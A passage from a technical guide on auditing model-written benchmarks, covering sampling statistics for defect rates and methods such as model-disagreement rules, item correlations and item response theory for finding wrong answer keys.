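because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper limit is 6% for a clean sample of 50, 2% for 150 and 1% for 300. Statisticians call this a 95% limit, since any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had never seen a certain complication, and gave it for samples of more than 30.

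The limit holds only for random samples. The first 50 items in a file may all come from one document, in which case they reveal little about the rest. An inspector who picks 50 passages and reads all four questions on each has inspected 200 items, but if a confusing passage spoils all four of its questions, the effective sample size is closer to 50.

### When the audit finds defects

Most audits find at least one defect, and then the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply. The Wilson interval works for any number of defects:

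[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of the sample that is defective, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The hand check of BenchMaker found 6 defects in 80 items, so *p* is 0.075. The formula gives (0.099 ± 0.063) / 1.048, so between 3.5% and 15.4% of the whole set could be defective.

Most introductory courses teach a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), but it is unreliable when defects are rare. For the *MisleadQA* audit, which found one defect in 150 items, it gives an interval of −0.6% to 2.0%, although a defect rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval is 0.1% to 3.7%. When an audit finds no defects, the simpler formula gives exactly 0%, with no margin of error.

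Bootstrapping has the same weakness. It estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the original one, so if the original has no defects, the new samples won't either. Arawjo (2026) simulated small evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. Many researchers don't estimate uncertainty at all. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

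Small audits are especially weak for comparing two groups of items. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), Wang, Hofweber and colleagues report that one of them checked answer keys from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. All 50 keys were right in a group of questions that one version of a model had answered correctly and another had not. In a second group, 47 of 50 were right. They suggest that the first group has better keys, which is plausible because a key that matches at least one model's answer is less likely to be wrong. But if the two groups had equally good keys, there would still be a 12% chance that all three wrong keys fell in the second group.

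A developer needs to inspect about 430 items from each group to have an 80% chance of telling a defect rate of 5% from one of 10%.

### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

Developers sometimes promise to inspect a fixed share of a set, such as 5%. That is 20 items from a set of 400 and 1,000 items from a set of 20,000. If inspectors find no flawed items in either sample, the upper limit on the share of flawed items is about 14% for the small set and 0.3% for the large one.

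According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, many factories once made the same mistake of inspecting a fixed percentage of each batch, believing that this gave equal protection. The textbook calculates how often a batch with 4% defective goods would pass if inspectors took a 10% sample and allowed no defects.

| Batch size | Sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 81% |
| 100 | 10 | 65% |
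| 200 | 20 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Less than 2% |

By contrast, the size of the batch hardly matters if the sample size stays the same. With a sample of 20 and a defect rate of 5%, a batch of 1,000 passes 35.5% of the time and an infinitely large one 35.8%.

The exception is a sample that covers much of the set, since the inspector has then seen many of the items directly. A correction for this multiplies the margin of error by

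√((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1))

where *N* is the size of the set. Inspecting 200 items out of 400 shrinks the margin by 29%, and inspecting all 400 reduces it to zero. For large sets the correction is negligible. The researchers behind *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used it when they audited 1,000 of 19,405 publications, where it reduces the largest possible margin from 3.1 points to 3.0.

The simple margin formula can be turned around to plan an audit. To estimate a defect rate near 5% to within 2 points, a developer needs

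*n*₀ = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

items from a very large set. For a set of *N* items, the number falls to *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1)/*N*), which is 446 for a set of 20,000 and 213 for a set of 400. The smaller set needs fewer inspections, but they cover more than half of it.

This assumes that the developer chooses the sample size in advance. A developer who recalculates the interval after every item and stops when it looks good will tend to stop after a lucky run. A confidence sequence is a wider interval that stays valid however often the developer recalculates it. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested this approach on 30,908 images, of which 8.09% had wrong labels. Two versions of its method typically needed 1,394 and 1,539 inspections to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, while an ordinary sample of fixed size would need about 710. Stopping early saves work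 only if the set is much better or much worse than expected.

### The trap of the small pilot

A developer still revising prompts will usually check only a handful of items from each version. In the study of model-written reading tests by Gill and colleagues, all 16 questions in a pilot were valid, but only 88.7% were valid in a larger sample. At that rate, 16 questions in a row will be valid 15% of the time (0.887¹⁶). When a sample of 16 has no defects, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the defect rate is 17%.

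Trying several prompts makes a clean pilot more likely. Suppose a developer writes five versions of a prompt, each of which produces 88.7% valid items, and checks 16 items from each. The chance that at least one version has 16 valid items is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 55%. The developer will choose that version and may believe the changes to the prompt helped.

The problem is worse if every version of the prompt writes questions about the same 16 passages. The developer sees what goes wrong with those passages and adds instructions to prevent it, which fits the prompt to them. The developer therefore has to estimate the defect rate from a fresh sample.

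### Accepting or rejecting a whole set

Sometimes a developer only needs to decide whether a set is good enough to release. Factories make this kind of decision with acceptance sampling. An inspector checks *n* items and accepts the batch if at most *c* are defective. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of a handbook from the American standards institute, gives the chance that a large batch passes:

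chance of passing = Σ C(*n*, *d*) *p*^*d* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *d*), for *d* = 0 to *c*

Each term is the chance of finding exactly *d* defects, and C(*n*, *d*) is the number of ways to choose *d* items from *n*.

One plan is to inspect 100 items and accept the set if at most two are defective. If 1% of the set is defective, the sample has no defects 36.6% of the time, one 37.0% of the time and two 18.5% of the time, so the set passes 92% of the time. If 5% is defective, those chances are 0.6%, 3.1% and 8.1%, and the set passes 12% of the time. Statisticians call the 8% chance of rejecting the good set the producer's risk and the 12% chance of accepting the bad one the consumer's risk.

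The table compares this plan with three others. The first is NIST's own example.

| Items inspected | Defects allowed | Passes with 1% defective | Passes with 3% | Passes with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 3 | 99.8% | 93% | 74% |
| 100 | 0 | 37% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 92% | 42% | 12% |
| 200 | 4 | 95% | 28% | 3% |

Allowing no defects in the sample rejects nearly two-thirds of sets with a defect rate of only 1%. *Statistical Quality Control* attributes such rules to the mistaken belief that a perfect sample means a perfect batch. Doubling both the sample size and the number of defects allowed keeps out more bad sets and accepts slightly more good ones.

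Developers of model-written tests can replace a rejected set in minutes, so they can more easily than factories keep trying until a set passes inspection. If the generator produces 5% defective items every time, each new set has about one chance in eight of passing, and the set that eventually passes will be no better than the first. After a rejection, the developer should find out what went wrong and change the generator or the filters before trying again.

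Passing inspection also gives a poor estimate of a set's defect rate. If a set passes with two defects in 100 inspected items, the Wilson interval for its defect rate is 0.6% to 7.0%, so the developer shouldn't advertise a rate of 2%.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged items separately

Filters can make an audit more efficient, because flagged items are much more likely to be defective. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 items. Inspectors check 100 random flagged items and find 40 defective, then check 100 random unflagged items and find 2 defective. To estimate the rate for the whole set, the developer weights each result by the size of its group:

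(1,000 × 0.40 + 9,000 × 0.02) / 10,000 = (400 + 180) / 10,000 = 5.8%

The filter's flag precision is 40%, and its flag recall is 400/580, or about 69%.

Pooling the two samples would give 42 defects in 200 items, or 21%. This is far too high because flagged items make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the set. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Reviewers checked 90 of 1,400 labels that language models had given to cybersecurity tasks, oversampling the kinds of label that indicated a problem. Two of the 90 labels were wrong (2.2%), but both came from a group of 149 tasks, so the weighted error rate was 0.85%.

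Samples of difficult cases can distort other measures too. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines an automatic scorer that flags made-up claims in models' responses. For one type of prompt, the scorer's precision was 67% in a sample of mostly difficult responses and 96% in a balanced sample. The difficult sample is good for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are.

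#### Which group causes the uncertainty?

In the example with 10,000 items, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 100) ≈ 2.6 points

so the defect rate is probably between 3.2% and 8.4%. The two terms under the root come from the flagged and the unflagged group, and the second is more than six times as large. If the developer inspected every flagged item, the margin would fall only to 2.5 points. If the developer inspected every unflagged item instead, it would fall below one point.

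The estimate of recall is even less certain. Two defects in 100 unflagged items have a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 7.0%, which means the filter missed between 50 and 630 defects. Its recall could be from 39% to 89%, even if the count of 400 flagged defects is exactly right. A developer who wants to know what a filter misses should therefore spend most of the inspection effort on items the filter passed.

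A simple random sample would have a margin of 3.2 points with 200 items and would need about 300 to match the separate samples. The best division of the 200 is 56 flagged and 144 unflagged items, which lowers the margin to 2.4 points. Developers can't know the best division in advance, but a small pilot can give a rough idea of it.

Taking equal samples from each group works much worse when the groups are small and numerous. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, grouped by the model's confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points for equal samples and 2.5 for samples proportional to group size. Most answers fell into one large group, so equal sampling put too many checks into the small ones.

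#### A real audit of this kind

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used separate samples to check 12,726 model-written items about products. Each item pairs a product description with a claim, such as that the color is silver, and a label marking the claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Seven models, each with three prompts, voted on every label. An expert reviewed all 1,416 labels that the models disagreed with and found that 946 (66.8%) were wrong.

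The errors that the expert found among the flagged labels put the error rate at 7.4%, but the expert also checked 400 labels that the vote had confirmed. None of the 100 with a unanimous vote was wrong, while 12 of the 300 with a split vote were. Weighting these errors by group size raises the estimated error rate of the original labels to 9.5%. An estimated 2.1% of labels were still wrong after the expert corrected the flagged ones, so the models missed roughly 270 wrong labels, for a recall of about 78%.

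The published 95% interval for the remaining errors, 1.0% to 3.3%, is probably too narrow because it treats labels with a unanimous vote as free of errors. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of 3%. Unanimous labels make up 36% of the set, so they could add as much as 1.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. The CyberGym audit is more careful because it acknowledges that groups without observed errors may still contain some, and it doesn't treat 0.85% as an upper limit.

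Breaking the results down further requires inspecting many more items. In Scarinci and colleagues' sample of 100 items per language, the error rate was 5% for Italian and 1% for French. The margins of error overlap, and the researchers estimate that they would need more than 1,000 items per language to detect such differences.

### When inspectors make mistakes

All these intervals assume that the inspectors are always right. If inspectors catch a share *r* of the defective items and wrongly reject a share *a* of the valid ones, then

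true defect rate = (observed rate − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

Suppose inspectors reject 20 of 400 items, or 5%. If they catch 70% of the defects and never reject a valid item, the estimated defect rate is 5/0.7 = 7.1%. If they also reject 1% of the valid items, the estimate falls to (5 − 1)/(70 − 1) = 5.8%. If they reject 5% of the valid items, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would explain every rejection. When defects are rare, even a few false alarms can change the estimate substantially, so a second person's check of every rejected item is worthwhile. This check removes most false alarms, leaving only missed defects to correct for.

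Secretly planting defects gives an estimate of *r*. If the inspectors catch 28 of 40, the estimate is 70%, with a Wilson interval of 55% to 82%. Correcting an observed defect rate of 5% for missed defects then gives 6.1% to 9.2%, before allowing for sampling error in the 5% itself. The real rate may be higher still, since planted defects are often more obvious than natural ones.

Missed defects also raise the upper limit from the 3/*n* rule to 3/(*r* × *n*), where *r* is the share of defects that inspectors catch. If inspectors catch 70% of defects and find none in a sample of 150, the upper limit on the defect rate is 2.9% instead of 2%.

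Even experts may give different counts. In *SynthAVE*, one expert labeled 400 items and overturned 12 of the models' decisions. A second expert relabeled the same items without seeing the first expert's answers and overturned only 5. By the second count, fewer than 1% of the final labels are wrong. Scarinci and colleagues also report that the two experts disagreed on just five labels, which is odd because their counts should then differ by at most five, not seven.

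A correction based on too few known cases can be useless. Crayton measured how often models made unsupported claims under two prompts and found an apparent difference of 11.3 percentage points. Correcting for the scorer's mistakes reduced this to 3.2 points, but the interval around that estimate ran from −14.6 to 19.7. The scorer's error rates came from only 48 responses per prompt. The scorer was also checked against another model, so nobody knows how either would compare with a person.

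### Combining many model judgments with a few human ones

A judge model can rate every item in a set cheaply, but its mistakes affect the raw defect rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction for imperfect inspectors to judge models. People label a sample that the judge has also rated, to measure how often it is right about defective items and about sound ones. The formula then uses those two rates to correct the judge's defect rate for the full set.

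Correcting a model judge's verdicts with human labels rarely saves human work. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and solver. Even in the best case, correcting the judge took fewer human labels than checking random answers by hand for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as checking random answers. A judge that approved every answer would have been almost as accurate, because GPT-5.5 got 81% of the questions right.

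Prediction-powered inference uses the judge differently. People inspect a random sample, as in an ordinary audit, and the judge's ratings adjust the result for luck in drawing the sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method, and later versions add an adjustable weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula that, for defect rates, amounts to

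estimate = defect rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share of the other items − flagged share of the sample)

Suppose people inspect 200 random items and find 14 defective (7%). The judge flags 24 of them (12%) but only 10% of the rest of the set, so the sample probably contains more than its share of defective items, making 7% too high. With λ = 1, as in the original method, the estimate is 7 + (10 − 12) = 5%, while λ = 0 ignores the judge and leaves the estimate at 7%.

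The estimate is right on average for any λ chosen in advance, even if the judge is biased. A judge that flags far too many items does so both in the sample and in the rest of the set, and the two cancel. But a bad choice of λ makes the estimate less precise. For the filter in the earlier example, which has a precision of 40% and a recall of 69%, these are the margins of error with 200 human inspections:

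| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, people only | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.38 | 2.8 points |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged items | 2.6 points |

Using the filter with λ = 1 is worse than ignoring it, because full weight treats every flag as a certain defect and most of this filter's flags are false alarms. The best weight is 0.38, the difference between the defect rates of flagged items (40%) and unflagged items (2%). In the example, this weight gives an estimate of 6.2%. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose the weight automatically from the data.

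For a simple yes-or-no flag, separate samples do slightly better and are easier to explain. Prediction-powered inference is more useful when people have already inspected a random sample, or when the judge gives a detailed score that would be awkward to divide into groups.

#### How good must the judge be?

The savings depend on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the human verdicts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that if a study would need *n** human reviews without a judge, it needs at least

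*n** × (1 − ρ²)

with one, no matter how many items the judge rates. For ρ² = 0.7, the minimum is 60 reviews instead of 200, and with 2,000 model ratings it takes 65.

A correlation that high is hard to reach when defects are rare. The filter in the example has a ρ² of only 0.24, so it could cut 200 reviews to about 150 at best. If 5.8% of items are defective, a filter needs precision and recall of about 85% each to reach a ρ² of 0.7. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if its ρ² is at least about 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Reaching 0.4 here would take precision and recall of about 65% each.

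The number of human labels also matters, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from them. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that a judge improves the estimate only above a certain sample size, and that a judge whose ratings are uncorrelated with the human ones always makes it worse. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. The developer should therefore calculate *n**, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such studies. These formulas give the ordinary sample sizes when the judge is uninformative.

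The method works only if people inspect a random sample of items. If they inspect only flagged items, they learn nothing about the defects that the judge missed, and no choice of λ can correct for those defects. The method also assumes that the human verdicts are correct, so it doesn't count defects that both the judge and the inspectors miss.

### Sample sizes by purpose

The numbers in the table assume random samples, careful inspectors and, unless noted, a large set.

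| Purpose | Items to inspect | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Find widespread faults before generating the full set | 15–20 for each generator, language and prompt | Misses a fault that affects 5% of items 46% of the time with 15 items and 36% with 20 |
| Show that the defect rate is below 2% | 150, with no defects | Upper limit of 2.9% if inspectors catch only 70% of defects |
| Show that the defect rate is below 1% | 300, with no defects | A single defect raises the upper limit above 1% |
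| Decide whether to release a set | 100, with at most two defects | Passes 92% of sets with 1% defective and 12% of those with 5% |
| Estimate a rate near 5% to within 2 points | About 460, or 210 from a set of 400 | To within 1 point takes about 1,800 |
| Compare two generators with rates of 5% and 10% | About 430 from each | Detects the difference 80% of the time |
| Estimate the recall of a filter like the one above | 100 flagged and 750 unflagged | Recall of 69%, with a range of about 58–79% |
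| Measure how many defects inspectors miss | 100 planted defects | Catch rate to within about 9 points |

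## Can other models find the errors that remain?

People can usually inspect only a sample of a large test, but language models can go through every item. Developers either collect many models' answers and look for suspicious patterns, or have a model review each item as a human inspector would.

### When most models disagree with the key

If seven of ten models answer 74 to the earlier question about ferry crews and the answer key says 112, someone should check the key. Flagging such disagreements by rule takes almost no extra work once the models have answered the test questions.

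Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, applied such a rule to ten models' answers on eight cybersecurity tests with 48,662 questions in total. The rule flagged a question if at least half of the models that gave a readable answer agreed on one that differed from the key. It flagged 1,140 questions.

GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions against outside sources. It searched official vulnerability databases and technical standards first, then security notices from software makers. If the sources were inconclusive, it could return "uncertain".

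| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Key correct | 653 | 65.4% |
| Key wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| Key and models' answer both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One wrong key is a simple arithmetic mistake. The question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The key is 60 bytes, but the standard defines the total as header plus data, which is 52 bytes, the answer most models gave.

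Other verdicts are more debatable. One question asks for the severity rating of a software flaw, but the official record contains two ratings, one matching the key and the other matching the models' answer. GPT-5.4 favored the models' answer because the description of the flaw mentions only a loss of service. In another case, the key lists options A and D, while most models chose all four. The passage GPT-5.4 quotes as evidence supports only A, which is in both answers.

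Two people reviewed 50 of the verdicts and upheld 46, or 92%, with a 95% interval of 81% to 97%. GPT-5.4 was wrong about two of the other four, and the cited sources were not enough to settle the last two. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models that took the tests, so it sometimes judged a dispute that involved its own answer. It doesn't seem to have favored the majority much, since it upheld the key in about two-thirds of cases.

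The 23.8% is the rule's flag precision, not the defect rate of the eight tests. The rule selects the questions most likely to have wrong keys, so its flagged questions have a much higher error rate than the tests as a whole. The 238 wrong keys are 0.5% of all 48,662 questions. The true rate is probably higher, because GPT-5.4 did not check the other 142 flagged questions or the 47,522 that the rule passed. A 1% error rate among the passed questions would add another 475 wrong keys. Only a random sample of unflagged questions, as in the audits described earlier, could provide an estimate of how many wrong keys the rule missed.

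### Why there are so many false alarms

Models often make the same mistakes, and when they share a mistake on a sound question, they disagree with its key just as they would if the key were wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 keys are wrong, and that a rule flags every question where most models disagree with the key. If the rule catches 80 of the wrong keys but most models also share a mistake on 3% of the 9,900 sound questions, it flags another 297 questions, and its precision is 21%. With better models that share a mistake on only 0.5% of the sound questions, the precision rises to 62%.

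Better models therefore make an audit more precise, even though they raise the defect rate when developers use them to select hard questions.

The way a test is run can also cause false alarms. Two of the eight tests, AthenaBench and SecEval, contain 21% of the questions but account for 89% of the flags. On SecEval, 927 questions have more than one correct option, but some are worded as if there were only one. Eight of the models gave a single letter on 10% to 33% of these. If most of them gave the same single letter on a question, the rule would have flagged its answer key even though the key was correct. Berriche and colleagues don't report how many flags arose this way.

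### When every model disagrees

Flagging a question only when every model gives the same answer and the key differs produces fewer false alarms. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key for 69 questions. The key was wrong for 63 of them, and Yue and Vance could not resolve the other six. The models' answer was right for 61 of the 63. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the second.

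One wrong answer key is for a question about an American who buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both US net exports and US output fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and output stays the same. Their answer is correct because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

Precision was at least 91% (63 of 69), compared with 24% in the cybersecurity audit. The stricter rule probably explains much of the gap, but the tests and models also differed.

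Requiring all the models to reject a key makes the check more precise but lowers its recall. *Are We Done with MMLU?* had already corrected 85 of the keys in the set through expert review, and the 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of those original keys, or 40%. A wrong key goes undetected if even one model agrees with it. That model may have made the same mistake as the key's author, or it may have memorized the key, since MMLU has been public for years.

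These figures allow a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. If the rule catches 40% of wrong keys and caught 63, the total is about 63/0.4, or 158, which is 2.9% of the questions. The experts' 85 and the 29 new ones make 114, so about 44 would still be undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the 85 keys were typical. If they were unusually easy to spot, the rule catches less than 40% of the rest, and the true total is higher.

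### Comparing strong models with weak ones

A vote gives every model the same weight, but a key is more suspicious when the best models disagree with it and the worst ones match it than when the reverse is true. The correlation between models' results on a question and their total scores measures this pattern.

Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test. If only the three best models answer a sound question correctly, the correlation between a model's test score and whether its answer matches the key is 0.87. If a question has a wrong key and only the two weakest models match it, the correlation is −0.87.

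Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, explain why a negative value is a warning sign. Reporting a single average score for each model makes sense if the test measures a single ability. In that case, the chance of answering any question correctly rises with that ability. If *p*ⱼ and *p*ₖ are the chances of being right on questions *j* and *k*, then across models

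covariance of the results on *j* and *k* = covariance of *p*ⱼ and *p*ₖ ≥ 0

because both chances rise together. A question that correlates negatively with the others breaks this pattern, so an expert should look at it.

Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by a signal of this kind, each question's average correlation with the others. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In one benchmark, 42 of the 50 (84%) were defective, and the share was lower in the other eight.

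The researchers also tested their signals on 997 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of them as invalid. The signals ranked many of these near the top and far fewer further down. Different signals found different errors, so combining them caught more. The researchers' expert also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier reviewers had missed.

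Some of the faults lay outside the question and the key. One problem asks what Peter pays for 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The answer is $7, but the scoring program rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote the price in the question's own format lost the point. An inspector who reads only the question and the key would approve this item. The fault shows up in the models' results because it penalizes a way of writing rather than a lack of ability.

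Finding other faults requires a reviewer with particular knowledge. One question in a Thai exam asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the software that read the scanned exam had misread the Thai numeral ๗ (7) as the similar ๓ (3), which left no correct option. A native speaker found the error after the signal flagged the question.

A negative correlation can also be a false alarm when a test measures several abilities. A small model trained mainly on Thai may answer questions about local customs better than stronger models do, which would make sound questions look suspicious. The signals also require results from many different models. Precision rose with the number of models and the number of companies that developed them, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Popular benchmarks already have such results, but the developer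 of a new model-written test would have to pay to get them.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, gives each question a curve that shows how the chance of matching the key changes with ability. The Rasch model, which Xu and colleagues used to rank models in *MathDuels*, is the simplest version. It can't describe a question on which ability lowers the chance of matching the key, but a version with four parameters can:

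chance of matching the key = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, scaled so that the average model is near 0 and most lie between −2 and 2. The other letters describe the question:

- *a* is how sharply the curve changes.
- *b* is the difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- *c* is the chance for a very weak model, such as 25% for a guess among four options.
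- *d* is the chance for an extremely strong model.

On a sound question, *d* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models find the correct answer and almost never match the key, so *d* is close to 0. The table shows both cases for *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25.

| Key | Weak model (*θ* = −2) | Average model (*θ* = 0) | Strong model (*θ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (*d* = 1) | 26% | 63% | 99% |
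| Wrong (*d* = 0) | 25% | 13% | Less than 1% |

Land and Bikel (2026) used this idea in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* to look for wrong keys among 20,986 items from seven tests. In four of the tests, a model has to pick the better response to a request. The other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, and left out models whose results were nearly the same as another's.

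They first estimated each model's ability from the questions on which better models clearly did better, so that wrong keys would have little influence. Then they fitted every question's curve twice. With *d* fixed at 1 the curve can only rise or stay flat, and with *d* fixed at 0 it can only fall or stay flat. The score compares how well the two curves fit:

score = average log-likelihood with *d* = 0 − average log-likelihood with *d* = 1

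The likelihood is the probability that a curve gives to the models' actual results. A positive score means that a falling curve fits better, so stronger models agree with the answer key less often.

Suppose ten models answer a question, and the key matches three of the five weaker models and none of the five stronger ones. The best-fitting rising curve is almost flat at 30%, which gives (3 ln 0.3 + 7 ln 0.7)/10 = −0.61. A falling curve can start at 60% for the weaker models and drop to nearly zero for the stronger ones, which gives (3 ln 0.6 + 2 ln 0.4)/10 = −0.34. The score is −0.34 + 0.61 = 0.27, so the question is worth checking.

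#### What the test found

Land and Bikel's test gave a positive score to 874 questions, about 5% of those with usable results. Of the 200 highest-scoring questions, 95% had wrong keys.

That figure leaves out questions without a clear best answer, which Land and Bikel labeled subjective. If these also count as defects, precision for all 874 flagged questions is 81%. By the same labels, about 3% of the unflagged questions, or roughly 550, were also wrong or subjective. About 710 of the flagged questions were defective, so the test found a little over half of the defects.

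A bigger caveat is that the labels came from a model, GPT-5.4, which read strong models' arguments for and against each key and decided whether the key was wrong. The test flags keys that strong models reject, so a strong model's verdict isn't independent evidence. If strong models make the same mistake on a question, the test will flag that question and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the flag. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis without GPT-5.4's own answers and got almost the same ranking, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that GPT-5.4 shares with the other models. When they read the top flagged items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 had caught many faults but sometimes accepted a key when the question had no single best answer.

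Another check used 165 very hard science questions from GPQA Diamond. Land and Bikel treated the answer keys as right because experts had written the questions and two other experts had answered each one correctly. Six questions still got a positive score. On such questions, weak models guess while stronger ones agree on a tempting wrong option, and this pattern can't be told apart from a wrong key by the answers alone. But a few of the six may be real defects. The question with the highest score is about what researchers should do before simulating how a drug binds to its target. Running laboratory tests first, which is the keyed answer, and narrowing down the drug's possible forms by their chemical properties, which stronger models prefer, both seem defensible.

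The results give no information about a question on which all models do equally well or badly, because strong and weak models do not differ on it. Land and Bikel first removed such questions, including 27 on which every general-purpose model disagreed with the key. They examined those 27 by hand.

#### Is the mathematics worth it?

A much simpler method is to rank questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key. The table compares the two methods' precision on their top 100 questions, again leaving out subjective ones.

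| Number of models | Ten strongest models | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 89% | 98% |
| 57 | 88% | 97% |
| 29 | 86% | 90% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 75% | 71% |

With 15 models, the two methods work about equally well. With seven, the simple one works better, although it then only counts how many of the seven disagree. A developer with only a few models can therefore skip the curves.

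#### Where the wrong keys came from

Many of the flagged items had answer keys set by a mechanical rule. In the hardest chat questions of RM-Bench, which tests whether models can recognize the better of two responses, GPT-4o wrote the good response and the bad one was a version with factual errors added, so the first was correct by definition. But some items pair a very short good response with a detailed bad one, and a reader may reasonably prefer the detailed one despite its error. Land and Bikel's test flagged 32% of these chat questions, compared with less than 1% of the multiple-choice questions based on GSM8K. Many of the flagged keys are technically correct, but the items don't measure what they should.

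Other errors came from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. Developers had built new tests from them and copied their wrong answers, sometimes into many variants of the same question. A developer who has a model rewrite existing questions should check the original answer keys first.

Wrong keys can also help show that a model has seen the test. On flagged items in the preference tests, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score responses, agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have learned from data that overlaps with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on them, but its answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

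### Having a model review each item

A model reviewer can examine a new test before any other model has taken it, and it can explain what is wrong. The audit of MedCalc-Bench is a good example because language models helped write the answer keys. The test asks for medical scores, such as a patient's risk of serious bleeding, based on a written case. To produce the keys, GPT-3.5 matched the cases with suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and a program calculated the result.

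Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test questions in the first published version. They worked in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each key along with the case and the facts that GPT-4 had extracted. It did this five times, and the key counted as suspicious if at least four reviews found an error.
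2. Gemini calculated the score afresh from the case and the question, without seeing the old key. It could search the web for the scoring rule, use a program for the arithmetic, or answer that the case lacked the necessary information. A new key counted if at least four of five attempts agreed.
3. Three physicians, who were also authors of the study, worked out 50 of the most disputed scores themselves.

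For numerical scores, the researchers measured the dispute between the keys as

difference = |old key − new key| / the larger of |old key| and |new key|

and treated anything above 5% as a likely error. An old key of 4 and a new key of 5 differ by 1/5, or 20%.

They conclude that at least 27% of the keys, or about 280, are probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the case. In July 2026 OpenAI similarly judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, to be broken.

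Physicians checked only a small part of the MedCalc-Bench results. They reviewed 50 disputed scores, and one physician looked at seven of the keys that Gemini had flagged as suspicious. On the 50 disputed scores, the physicians' answers matched the new key 37 times, the old key 10 times and neither key three times. The old key was therefore wrong in 40 of the 50 cases, which is good evidence that most of the disputes reflect real errors.

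But the words "at least" are too strong. If one in five of all the suspected errors is a false alarm, as in this sample, the share of bad keys falls from 27% to about 22%. False alarms could be even more common among keys that differ only slightly, since the physicians reviewed the largest disputes. Only one physician worked on each case, so the study doesn't show how often physicians would disagree with one another.

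Gemini's new keys also differed from the physicians' answers in 13 of the 50 cases. A developer who replaced every disputed key would fix many errors but add some new ones. If there is no time for a physician to review a disputed question, deleting it is safer than replacing its key.

### Giving the key a defender

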